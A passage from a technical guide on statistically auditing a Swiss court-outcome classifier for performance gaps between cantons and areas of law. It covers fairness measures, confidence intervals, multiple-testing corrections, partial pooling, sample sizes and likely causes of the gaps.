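The scores mean the same thing in both cantons, but the classifier is much more likely to miss an appellant with a good case in canton B. If the error rates are equal instead, a prediction of approval is less reliable in canton B. With the earlier example's true positive rate of 60% and false positive rate of 20%, such a prediction is right 56% of the time in canton A and 25% in canton B.

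For yes/no predictions, an equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the exact trade-off. In the terms used here, with *p* as the approval rate:

False-approval rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall for approvals

As *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes, two groups can have equal recall and equal precision. But if *p* differs between them, their false-approval rates must differ too, unless precision is 100% and there are no false approvals. To match canton A's precision in canton B while still finding 60% of approvals, the model would have to cut its false-approval rate in canton B from 20% to 5.2%.

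*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) observes that the theorem applies to a single output, and that calibrated scores can sometimes produce yes/no predictions with equal error rates. In the earlier example, suppose each appeal's score is the approval rate among appeals from the same canton with the same prediction. In canton A, the score is 56% if the classifier predicts approval and 18% if not, and in canton B, 25% and 5%. These scores are calibrated, and a cut-off of 20% restores the equal error rates. A cut-off of 50% does not, because it would leave canton B with no predicted approvals. This is only a partial solution, because even with the 20% cut-off, a client in canton B who is told only "approval" has a 25% chance of it.

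The auditor therefore has to choose a measure that suits how the predictions will be used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false-positive rates for detention decisions, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads. Sorting appeals for early reading is most like screening, so the auditor should compare false-dismissal rates first. If a lawyer quotes the predicted percentage to a client, the classifier needs to be calibrated.

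### Summarising many groups

With 26 cantons, a single figure for the size of the differences is convenient. Three are common. For *G* groups with scores *s*₁ to *s*_G and an unweighted mean *s̄*:

- Best minus worst = max(*s*_g) − min(*s*_g)
- Standard deviation across groups = √[ (1/*G*) × Σ(*s*_g − *s̄*)² ]
- Worst-group score = min(*s*_g)

Chance distorts all of these summaries, especially when groups are small. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 100 groups of 50 cases with a true score of 80% in every group. Chance alone would typically give these groups a standard deviation of nearly six points, a best score of about 92% and a worst of about 66%. Someone who saw only those figures would report a 26-point gap that doesn't exist. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the easiest to correct, by subtracting the average squared standard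 error of the group scores and treating a negative result as zero. Chance also affects comparisons between attributes, because 26 small cantons will tend to show a larger spread than three languages even if the true differences are the same.

A smaller spread between groups isn't always an improvement, because the average and worst-group scores can fall at the same time. Chalkidis and colleagues tried Group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly. Across the Swiss areas of law, it reduced the standard deviation of macro-F1 from 9.6 to 5.6, but it also reduced the mean from 69.4 to 57.5 and the worst-group score from 56.9 to 52.6.

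The worst-group score would have revealed that failure, but it depends on only one group. It ranks a model that scores 60 in all four areas of law above one that scores 59 in public law and 80 in the other three. If the underlying measure is macro-F1, the "worst" group may just be the one with the fewest approvals.

### Whether equal performance means fairness

Chalkidis and colleagues define a fair classifier as one that performs similarly across all groups. They argue that equal representation in the training data is not enough, because people are affected by how well the system works for them. If a tool works better for lawyers in one region than in another, it may widen the gap between their clients.

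Pfohl and colleagues argue that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. Suppose the best possible model correctly predicts 95% of clear appeals and 60% of borderline ones. If 80% of appeals are clear in one canton and 40% in another, its accuracy is 88% in the first and 74% in the second. The scores can only be equalised by making the model worse in the first canton. A model that scored 74% in both would look fair while making avoidable errors in the first.

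Calibration is a better technical test, though a poor model can also be calibrated. In all six kinds of difference between groups that Pfohl and colleagues study, the best possible model is calibrated for every group if it is given each case's group. They assume that the recorded outcomes are unbiased and that accurate prediction serves the system's purpose. Neither assumption is safe for court decisions, because if judges treat two cantons differently without good reason, an accurate model will reproduce the difference.

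The objection is a persuasive reason not to treat a gap as proof that the developers did something wrong. But a lawyer in the canton with 74% accuracy still has the weaker tool, whatever the reason. Unequal performance can be a good reason not to use a classifier for some appeals, even if nobody could build a better one.

| Use | Compare between groups | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| A court reads likely approvals first | Share of each group's approvals that reach the top of the joint list | Share of each group's dismissals that do |
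| A lawyer quotes a client a chance of success | Calibration plot | AUROC, since a constant score can be calibrated |
| A client hears only "approval" or "dismissal" | Share of each prediction that is correct | Approval rate |
| A legal-aid office selects appeals for full review | Net benefit at an agreed cut-off | Net benefit of reviewing everything |
| A clerk acts only on confident predictions | Error rate above the confidence cut-off | Share of cases above it |
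| A researcher compares groups with different approval rates | Recall for each outcome, or balanced accuracy if one figure is needed | Number of approvals and dismissals |
| An auditor summarises many groups | Standard deviation corrected for chance | Mean, worst-group score and all group scores |

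## Telling a real gap from chance

Whatever measure an auditor chooses, the score for a small group depends heavily on which few cases happened to reach the court. Jura accounts for 630 of the 31,094 French-language decisions that Niklaus and colleagues collected. The French test set contains 6,820 decisions, including 1,264 approvals. If Jura's share of the cases is the same in the test set and its approval rate is average, it has:

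630 × 6,820 / 31,094 ≈ 138 test decisions

630 × 1,264 / 31,094 ≈ 26 approvals

Suppose the classifier correctly predicts 60% of those approvals. The quantity of interest is the recall it would have on an endless supply of similar appeals, and 26 cases give only an estimate of that. The standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true value, is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] for a proportion *p* based on *n* cases. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so the margin for Jura is:

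1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 26) ≈ 0.19, or 19 percentage points

| Canton | Test decisions | Approvals | 95% interval around a recall of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 2,044 | 379 | 55% to 65% |
| Jura | 138 | 26 | 41% to 79% |
| Appenzell Outer-Rhodes (German) | 14 | 3 | Too few approvals for the formula |

If the model finds two of Appenzell's three approvals, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives an interval of 9% to 99%.

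An audit compares groups, so it should use the margin of error for the difference between two scores. The standard error of that difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For Jura and Geneva the margin is again about 19 points, nearly all of it due to Jura. Checking whether the two scores' intervals overlap can miss a gap that this calculation would detect. For example, two cantons of Geneva's size each have a margin of five points, so their intervals overlap when their scores are eight points apart, even though that gap exceeds the seven-point margin for the difference.

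### Bootstrap intervals for macro-F1

Macro-F1 is not a simple proportion, so the formula above does not apply to it. The usual solution is the bootstrap, in which the auditor draws many new test sets from the existing one and sees how much the score varies. For the macro-F1 gap between Geneva and Jura, the steps are:

1. List each canton's test decisions with the court's outcome and the model's prediction.
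2. Draw 138 decisions at random from Jura's list, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Draw 2,044 from Geneva's list in the same way.
3. Calculate macro-F1 for each canton from the drawn decisions and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the gaps and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining gaps span the 95% interval.

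Resampling takes seconds because the model doesn't need retraining. However, the interval is still unreliable for very small groups. If the model found all three of Appenzell's approvals, every draw containing an approval would show a recall of 100%, and the interval would have no width.

The steps also assume that the cases are independent. Suppose two defendants appeal against the same ruling and the court writes two decisions with almost identical facts. The model will probably get both right or both wrong. If Jura's 26 approvals were 13 such pairs, the margin on its recall would be 27 points instead of 19. The auditor should then draw whole proceedings, keeping the decisions from each one together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions, because its language models answer several paraphrases of each one.

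Whole courts are the right unit to resample if the conclusion is meant to cover courts outside the data. If an auditor wants to claim that the classifier does worse on appeals from rural cantons in general, thousands of cases from six rural cantons are still a sample of six, and an interval based on six units is rough at best. For a claim about Jura alone, resampling proceedings within Jura is enough.

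### Variation between training runs

The plus-or-minus figures that Niklaus and colleagues print beside their scores are standard deviations over five training runs, all tested on the same cases. They therefore do not measure how much a score would vary with a different sample of cases. For the German model's macro-F1, they are 3.0 points in public law and 2.5 in penal law. If the runs had made identical predictions, the standard deviation would be zero, even for a canton with three approvals.

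Performance can vary widely between training runs. One multilingual version of Hierarchical BERT had an accuracy of 72.4 ± 16.6 on the Italian cases, so audits of two different runs could produce very different results.

The uncertainty that matters depends on the claim. A court that has bought one trained model needs to know how that model would do on other cases, and can ignore variation between training runs. A researcher who says that a training method works badly in public law has to allow for variation between cases and between training runs. One way to do this is to pick a training run at random at the start of each bootstrap round and use its predictions for both groups, although five runs are too few for a precise result.

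Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between public and penal law by either measure. The German test set has about 530 approvals in public law and 610 in penal law, so the margin of error on recall is around four points in each. The 29-point gap in macro-F1 is nearly ten times the larger of the two areas' standard deviations.

### Comparing many groups

The differences between cantons are much less certain. A difference is "significant at the 5% level" if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the classifier truly performs equally well on both groups. Twenty-six cantons make 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 pairs, so about 16 would look significant even if the classifier worked equally well everywhere.

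Comparing the best group with the worst can make chance variation look like a real gap. If eight groups have the same true score, measured with equal precision, the highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 2.8 standard errors on average. With 100 approvals in each group and a recall of 60%, that is 14 points. The significance threshold for two groups chosen in advance is also about 2.8 standard errors, so an auditor who applies it to the best and worst groups will find a "significant" gap about half the time. The correct threshold for the extremes of eight groups is about 4.3 standard errors, or 21 points here.

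Berne has the lowest macro-F1 of the eight origins of the French-language cases. Its score of 59.2 is 12.6 points below Geneva's and is based on at most 137 test cases, with 13 approvals. If the model found five of the 13 and wrongly predicted approval for 17 dismissals, its macro-F1 would be about 59, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The gap to Geneva would then be just significant if an auditor had chosen Berne before seeing the scores, but Berne attracts attention only because it came last. Niklaus and colleagues allow that the differences between cantons may be "purely coincidental", and for Berne that is quite plausible.

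#### Permutation tests

A permutation test can check all the cantons at once. To test recall, the auditor takes only the approved appeals, notes whether the model predicted each one correctly, and measures how much recall varies between cantons. The auditor then shuffles the canton labels among these appeals, keeping the number in each canton the same, and measures the variation again. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that produced at least as much variation as the real labels. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce this much variation.

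The measure of variation should give more weight to larger cantons, because the simple difference between the best and worst cantons' scores would depend mostly on small cantons like Appenzell.

Roy and colleagues use a permutation test in their clinical audit procedure, shuffling the group labels separately among patients with and without the disease. Court cases should also be shuffled separately by outcome, because mixing the outcomes would change each canton's approval rate with every shuffle. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) object in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* that permutation tests require the data to have the same distribution in every group. This is a problem for macro-F1, since a test can reject equality merely because approval rates differ. It matters less for recall, because the prediction for each approved appeal is either right or wrong, so groups with equal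 recall have equal distributions.

#### Corrections for multiple testing

If the overall test finds a difference, the auditor will want to know which cantons are responsible. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 325 pairs the threshold becomes 0.00015, which a permutation test with 5,000 shuffles cannot reach, because its smallest possible p-value is about 0.0002. Comparing each canton with a fixed benchmark instead of every other canton reduces the number of tests to 26.

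Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's, but both keep the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure offers a weaker guarantee, limiting the expected share of false findings among all findings. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 5% times its rank divided by *m*, and counts it and all those before it as findings. The example below uses invented p-values for eight regions, each compared with a benchmark.

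| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.450 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction for multiple comparisons, five regions differ significantly from the benchmark. Four of them remain significant with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and only one with Holm. Holm suits the few confirmatory comparisons in an audit plan, and Benjamini-Hochberg suits an exploratory search whose findings the auditor will test again.

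Either correction works only if the auditor counts every test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore applies the correction to all pairwise comparisons before it displays any of them.

#### Intervals for the overall spread

The corrected variance across groups, which removes the part due to chance, also needs a confidence interval, and the ordinary bootstrap gives a badly wrong one. Resampling the cases adds more random variation to what is already in the data. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 groups on which the model performed equally well, and none of the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero. When they corrected each bootstrap draw for both sources of variation, subtracting roughly twice as much, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

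Correcting the intervals can change the conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes from US census data and compared its true positive rate across age groups and across racial groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated real differences in both comparisons, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero.

### Pulling small groups towards the mean

Partial pooling replaces each group's score with a compromise between that score and the overall mean. The compromise depends on how precisely the auditor has measured the group:

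Pooled estimate = *w* × group's score + (1 − *w*) × overall mean

*w* = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true scores across groups, estimated from the corrected variance, and SE is the standard error of the group's score. The example below uses invented recalls, an overall mean of 60% and a τ of five points.

| Canton | Approvals found | Observed recall | Weight *w* | Pooled estimate |
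|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 208 of 379 | 55% | 0.80 | 56% |
| Jura | 12 of 26 | 46% | 0.21 | 57% |
| Appenzell Outer-Rhodes | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0.03 | 58% |

Pooling reverses the order of the cantons. Geneva's modest shortfall is the best supported of the three, and Appenzell's zero provides almost no evidence. If the assumptions hold, the pooled estimates will on average be closer to the truth than the raw ones, so they are a better guide to where an auditor should look next.

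Pooled estimates are a poor guide to whether one small canton has a serious problem. If the classifier failed on nearly every good appeal from Appenzell, pooling would hide the kind of failure an audit is supposed to find. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), which estimates school test results for small groups of pupils, found that a standard pooling model gave efficient but overconfident estimates. The smallest groups in that study averaged about two pupils per state. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) favors confidence intervals for small groups because Bayesian estimates, though possibly more accurate, do not allow the same statistical and ethical assessment.

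The choice of smoothing model also affects how much the scores change. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the type and amount of smoothing as open practical questions that need formal validation. An auditor who uses pooled estimates should report the raw counts beside them, so readers can see that the "58%" for Appenzell is based on three appeals.

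### Flagging a gap and certifying that there is none

An auditor may want to show that a classifier performs worse for a group, or to reassure a court that it doesn't perform much worse for any group. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) call the first task flagging and the second certifying. To flag a group, the auditor starts by assuming that the gap is within a stated tolerance and needs evidence that it is larger. To certify, the auditor starts from the opposite assumption and needs evidence that the gap is within the tolerance. With little data, neither attempt will succeed.

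Cherian and Candès consider wrongly certifying a group worse than wrongly flagging one, so they set a stricter standard for certification. They flag groups with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are wrong. They set that limit at 10% for COMPAS and tested for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the average. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

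For certificates, the margins should hold for all groups at once. To set them, the auditor resamples the whole test set many times and records how far each group's gap moves from its observed value, scaled for the size of the group. The auditor keeps the largest movement from each round, and the 95th percentile of these sets the margin for every group. Margins this strict can miss groups that deserve a certificate, especially when the test set is small. In one simulation, at a 10% error level, a related yes/no version of the procedure certified 14.5% of the deserving groups with 100 test cases and 71% with 1,600.

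Tang and colleagues replace the bootstrap with empirical likelihood. To judge whether a particular gap is plausible, the auditor finds the smallest change to the weights of the test cases that would produce exactly that gap. If that change is large, the gap is implausible. The remaining gaps form the confidence region. In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 cases, the 95% confidence regions contained the true values 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for one of Cherian and Candès's bootstrap methods.

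The intervals are an improvement, but the "certificate of fairness" that Tang and colleagues derive from them is not, because they issue it whenever the data are compatible with a gap of zero. A smaller test set therefore makes a certificate easier to get, and a canton with three approvals would nearly always qualify. An auditor can use the same intervals but issue a certificate only if the whole interval lies below the tolerance.

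Tang, Xie and Zhu, in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (October 2026), build a tolerance into a test that certifies violations. They declare a violation if the lower bound for the gap is above the tolerance. If the lower bound is between zero and the tolerance, the gap is real but may be acceptable. They also offer a more sensitive test for early warnings, which raises more false alarms near the tolerance. Neither test certifies that a group is safe, because that requires an upper bound for the gap.

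With both bounds, an auditor can sort groups as in this invented example, where the tolerance is a shortfall of 10 points in recall.

| Shortfall | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 11 to 19 | Flag: the gap exceeds the tolerance |
| 4 points | 1 to 7 | Certify: there is a gap, but it is within the tolerance |
| 12 points | 3 to 21 | There is a gap, which may or may not exceed the tolerance |
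| 2 points | −17 to 21 | Unknown |

The last row is typical of a small canton. Its result would not be statistically significant in a conventional test, and readers easily mistake this for evidence that the classifier works equally well there. Suppose the true recall is 60% in Geneva and 50% in Jura. With 379 and 26 approvals, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about one time in six. Even if the observed recall were the same in both cantons, the auditor could rule out only a shortfall in Jura of more than about 16 points.

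Roy and colleagues had the same problem with their simulated clinical data. The largest gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 percentage points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had so few positive cases that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. For 12 of the 15 patient attributes they tested, they had too little data to reliably detect a gap of the size they observed.

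### How many approvals an audit needs

An auditor can work out before scoring which gaps the test set is large enough to detect. For two groups of equal size with true recalls *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of approvals needed in each is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap, known as 80% power. To detect a difference between 60% and 50%:

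*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385 approvals

At an approval rate of 20%, each group needs about 1,900 appeals to yield the required 380 or so approvals. Jura has about 26 approvals in four years of test data, so collecting enough would take about 60 years. Detecting a difference between 60% and 40% requires only about 94 approvals per group, because doubling the gap cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter.

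Certifying that a gap is small usually takes even more data. To show with 80% power that a group's shortfall is below five points when the true gap is zero, an auditor needs nearly 1,200 approvals in each group, and the whole French test set has only 1,264.

Roy and colleagues likewise calculate the smallest detectable gap from the number of positive cases in the smallest group. For combinations of race and insurance, where that number averaged about three, their formula gives 102 percentage points, above the maximum possible gap of 100.

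The Arvenian audit plan sets a minimum of 50 approvals per province. The test set should contain 1,440 approvals, or about 103 for an average province. Comparing a province that has 50 approvals with the rest of the country would reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points or more. Reliably detecting a 15-point gap requires about 92 approvals in the province, or about 175 if the auditor applies a Bonferroni correction for all 14 provinces. Few provinces will have 175, so the auditor raises the minimum to 92 and keeps individual provinces on the exploratory list.

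The confirmatory comparisons can detect smaller gaps. If administrative and criminal appeals each make up a quarter of the caseload, each has about 360 approvals, enough to detect a gap of just over 10 points. The plan's second check on the exploratory findings is too weak, because the 2026 appeals will include only about 34 approvals per province. That is enough to confirm a gap of 25 points but not one of 15. The auditor therefore revises the plan and will test any provinces with suspiciously low scores as one group in 2026.

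## Gaps between regions and areas of law, and how to find their causes

The 29-point gap between penal and public law is unlikely to be due to chance. The cause must lie in the software, the training data or the cases. Checking them in that order makes sense because a software fault is easy to find and would distort every later comparison. The gaps between cantons and between regions are smaller, and some of them may be due to chance.

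### Scores by area of law, canton and region

The table covers the German test cases in the 2021 paper by Niklaus and colleagues. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the approval rate, accuracy and macro-F1.

| Area of law | Test cases | Approval rate | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Approvals found (estimate) | Dismissals found (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penal | 2,900 | 21.0% | 88.4 | 82.6 | 73% | 92% |
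| Social | 2,661 | 19.3% | 75.4 | 69.4 | 81% | 74% |
| Civil | 1,574 | 16.5% | 78.9 | 65.9 | 52% | 84% |
| Public | 2,587 | 20.6% | 64.8 | 53.7 | 38% | 72% |

Macro-F1 changes with the approval rate, but penal and public law have almost the same approval rate. If penal law kept its error rates but had public law's approval rate, its macro-F1 would fall by about 0.1 points. The approval rate matters more for the gap between social and civil law. If social law kept its estimated error rates but had civil law's approval rate, its macro-F1 would be about 67.6, so the approval rate could account for roughly half of that 3.5-point gap.

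The estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over five training runs, and accuracy in public law varied by eight points between runs. Even so, the estimated balanced accuracy in public law is only about 55%, compared with 50% for a rule that ignores the case.

For cantons, Niklaus and colleagues published scores on the French test cases:

| Origin | Training cases | Approval rate (test) | Macro-F1 |
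|---|---|---|---|
| Jura | 425 | 15.7% | 74.2 |
| Geneva | 6,017 | 21.8% | 71.8 |
| Vaud | 5,684 | 17.0% | 71.1 |
| Neuchâtel | 1,226 | 14.9% | 70.8 |
| Fribourg | 1,121 | 14.7% | 68.1 |
| Federal courts | 227 | 26.7% | 65.5 |
| Valais | 1,399 | 20.6% | 64.0 |
| Berne | 332 | 9.5% | 59.2 |

Niklaus and colleagues could not explain the differences, and report that the scores correlate with neither the number of cases nor the approval rate. For example, Valais has three times as many training cases as Jura but scores ten points lower. The rank correlation between score and number of training cases is about 0.4, but with only eight origins, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Niklaus and colleagues mention social and economic factors as possible causes to study in future work.

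Chalkidis and colleagues report scores for larger regions in Switzerland and China:

| Swiss region | Training cases | Macro-F1 | Chinese region | Training cases | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Switzerland | 5,707 | 73.6 | Beijing | 16,588 | 66.8 |
| North-western Switzerland | 5,655 | 72.8 | Hunan | 12,760 | 59.5 |
| Région lémanique | 13,436 | 71.3 | Guangxi | 8,674 | 58.9 |
| Espace Mittelland | 8,257 | 69.8 | Zhejiang | 4,160 | 58.8 |
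| Central Switzerland | 4,779 | 69.5 | Guangdong | 12,278 | 58.0 |
| Zürich | 8,788 | 68.5 | Liaoning | 13,934 | 56.7 |
| Ticino | 2,255 | 68.3 | Sichuan | 11,606 | 56.4 |
| Federation | 1,308 | 63.9 | | | |

The Swiss and Chinese halves of the table are not comparable. The Chinese model reads the facts of a criminal case and predicts which of six bands the prison sentence falls into, from no prison to more than ten years. Nearly all of the spread in the Chinese scores comes from Beijing, since the other six regions are within about three points of one another. The Swiss range is best taken from the paper's table, because the running text mistakenly gives Eastern Switzerland and the Federation the scores of Beijing and Sichuan.

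The widest geographical gap in the paper is in cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where the model predicts which articles of the human rights convention a state has violated. It scored 70.2 in cases against Central and Eastern European states and 48.7 in cases against the others, a gap of 21.5 points. Another table in the same paper gives an average of 53.2 for the two groups and 44.9 for the worse one, which implies a gap of 16.6 points, so the gap is large but its size is uncertain.

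### Software faults

In 2021 the Italian score was 13 points below the French score. The gap shrank to about four points when Niklaus and colleagues revised their software for their 2022 study of transfer between languages, regions and areas of law.

One of the revisions changed how the software handles short texts. Hierarchical BERT takes four blocks of 512 tokens, but 5,479 of the 9,725 German test decisions fit into one block. The software fills the other three with padding, a dummy symbol that the model is supposed to ignore. The 2021 version also put the markers that normally open and close a text into these empty blocks, so the model may have processed the blocks as very short texts and mixed them into its representation of the case. The 2022 version leaves the markers out of empty blocks.

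| Macro-F1 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 68.5 | 69.6 |
| French | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| Italian | 57.1 | 68.2 |
| Best minus worst | 13.1 | 3.8 |

Niklaus and colleagues think the padding had a large effect, but they changed other things too. They used a different type of network to combine the blocks, and they tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. The 2021 paper used one rate for all its BERT models, and the later study found that this rate made training unstable for RoBERTa models, the family that includes the French and Italian models.

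One of the 2021 results suggests that padding was not the main cause. Niklaus and colleagues also tested Long BERT, which reads up to 2,048 tokens as a single text and so has no empty blocks. It scored 59.8 on Italian, only 2.7 points above Hierarchical BERT and more than eight below the revised model. Unstable training is at least as plausible an explanation, especially because there were so few Italian training decisions. In 2021, the Italian score varied by 6.1 points between runs, compared with 1.6 for the German score.

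Whichever revision was responsible, about nine of the 13 points came from how the researchers had built and trained the model. An auditor who had accepted the 2021 scores without question might have looked for the cause in Ticino's courts. A simple, direct test of the padding would have been to add an empty block to a short decision and check that the prediction stayed the same.

### Too little training data

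The group with the fewest training cases does not always have the worst score, even though a model usually improves with more examples. Chalkidis and colleagues checked this for ten attributes across their four datasets, including region, area of law, and applicants' age and gender. The group with the fewest training cases had the worst score for only four of the ten.

Even four is not much evidence. If the number of cases had no effect, the smallest group would still come last by chance half the time for an attribute with two groups and one time in eight for the Swiss regions. Across all ten attributes, the smallest group would be expected to come last 3.4 times by chance.

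Public law has the most training cases of the four areas, so a lack of data cannot explain its score. Adding data from the other areas barely helps. In the 2022 study, a model trained only on public law scored 56.4 on public-law cases, and one trained on all four areas, with about four times as many texts, scored 58.0.

The evidence for a shortage of training cases is better for Italian. A multilingual model trained only on the Italian decisions scored 65.9 on the Italian test cases. The same model trained instead on about 57,000 German and French decisions scored 68.1. If Italian-language cases were unusual in a way that affected prediction, the model with no Italian training cases should have done worse. Adding machine-translated cases also raises the Italian score.

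An auditor can test the effect of the number of training cases more directly by training on a quarter, a half and all of a group's cases. If the group's score is still rising when all the cases are used, more cases would probably help. If the score levels off early, the cause of the gap is something else.

Chalkidis and colleagues also found that changes in the proportions of outcomes between the training and test periods were generally not associated with low scores. They then calculated the share of each group's test cases that had the outcome the model predicts worst. In the human rights cases, that share was 57% for the lower-scoring group of states and 7% for Central and Eastern Europe. Much of the gap in scores may therefore be due to the mix of outcomes in each group. But the lower-scoring states also supply only a fifth of the training cases, and their outcomes changed more over time,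 so these data are not enough to separate the three possible causes.

### Case mix and standardisation

Case mix alone can produce a sizeable gap. Suppose the classifier makes errors on 35% of public-law appeals and 10% of penal-law appeals, in both canton C and canton D. (The real German figures are 35% and 12%.)

| | Canton C | Canton D |
|---|---|---|
| Public-law appeals (errors) | 300 (105) | 700 (245) |
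| Penal-law appeals (errors) | 700 (70) | 300 (30) |
| Overall error rate | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| **Error rate with half of each area** | **22.5%** | **22.5%** |

The overall error rates differ by 10 points, although an appellant with a given kind of case is equally well served in both cantons. The last row is the result of standardisation, which recomputes each group's score as if all groups had the same case mix:

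Standardised error rate of a group = Σ over areas (standard share of the area × the group's error rate in that area)

Here the standard shares are 50% and 50%, so both cantons get 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 10% = 22.5%.

The formula works for error rates and accuracy because they are averages over cases. To standardise recall for approvals, the auditor applies the formula to the approved appeals alone, using the area shares among approvals. Macro-F1 is not an average over cases, so the auditor has to weight the cases first. Each case's weight is the standard share of its area divided by that area's actual share in the group. A public-law case from canton D would have a weight of 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. The auditor then calculates macro-F1 from the confusion matrix of the weighted cases.

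Case mix explains only part of the real Swiss gaps. Chalkidis and colleagues compared their best and worst regions within two areas of law:

| Macro-F1 | Public law | Penal law | All areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Switzerland | 55.9 | 87.0 | 73.6 |
| Federation | 54.5 | 72.8 | 63.9 |
| Gap | 1.4 | 14.2 | 9.7 |

The share of public law cases is about 15 percentage points higher in the Federation than in Eastern Switzerland. Public law scores about 17 points below the average of the other three areas, so this difference might lower the Federation's overall score by roughly two or three points. That leaves most of the 9.7-point gap unexplained. Chalkidis and colleagues conclude that case mix does not explain the disparities, which is clearly correct for penal law.

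In public law the two regions score almost the same, and so do French and Italian cases. These similar scores are hardly reassuring, because random guessing gets a macro-F1 of about 50 and a classifier that scores 55 has little room to score lower for any group.

The gap differs so much between the two areas that a standardised figure would depend on the mix of cases chosen. The gap would nearly disappear if the mix were mostly public law, and would be larger than it is now if the mix were mostly penal law. The auditor should fix the mix in the plan, for instance by using that of the court's whole caseload, and also report each area separately.

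Standardising by area does not remove differences in case mix within each area. The Federal Criminal Court tries offences such as terrorism and organised crime, while cantonal courts deal with most thefts, assaults and traffic offences. All of these count as penal law once they reach the Federal Supreme Court. The 14-point gap could therefore still come from differences in case mix that the dataset does not record.

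The human rights cases show a similar pattern when Chalkidis and colleagues split them by applicants' gender and age. The gap between the two groups of states is 21 points among men and 14 among women, so a difference in applicants' gender does not explain it. Among applicants aged 35 or under, the gap is only four points, and nobody has explained why.

### Less settled law and longer texts

The experts Niklaus and colleagues consulted said that Swiss penal case law is more consistent than that of other areas, with fewer outlying judgments. This explanation is reasonable, but it is the experts' opinion, and Niklaus and colleagues did not measure consistency. They add that a court must decide for the accused when in doubt in penal cases. It is not obvious how this would make appeals easier to predict, since the Federal Supreme Court mostly reviews the lower court's reasoning and does not weigh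 the evidence again.

They also suggest that the facts are more informative in penal law, where clerks estimated that writing them takes about 45% of the drafting time, compared with 10% in other areas. More detail could legitimately help the classifier. But the extra time also gives clerks more opportunity to word the facts to support the reasoning, and any advantage the classifier gains from that would disappear on pending appeals.

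Recent language models also do better on criminal cases in some respects. In *ChJGBench*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of 3,462 Chinese cases and had them write the court's reasoning and ruling. The models' average F1 for citing the correct statutes was 62 in criminal cases, 44 in administrative cases and 34 in civil cases. Hu and colleagues suggest that criminal judgments may be more uniform in structure and reasoning, which could explain the gap.

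The order changes when models predict outcomes. All nine models were better at predicting whether the court upheld, partly upheld or rejected the plaintiff's claims in administrative cases than in civil ones, by an average of five points of macro-F1. In Switzerland, scores are 12 points higher for civil law than for public law, and Swiss public-law appeals are the nearest equivalent of Chinese administrative cases. Public law is therefore not harder to predict than civil law everywhere, though the proportions of the three outcomes may differ between the Chinese case types and affect the scores. The benchmark has no equivalent measure for criminal cases.

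Text length is easier to measure. On the German cases, Long BERT's scores fell steadily as the facts became longer:

| Length of the facts | Test cases | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 512 tokens | 5,479 | 72.2 |
| 513 to 1,024 | 3,364 | 63.4 |
| 1,025 to 2,048 | 788 | 60.2 |
| 2,049 to 4,096 | 82 | 50.9 |
| 4,097 to 8,192 | 12 | 33.1 |

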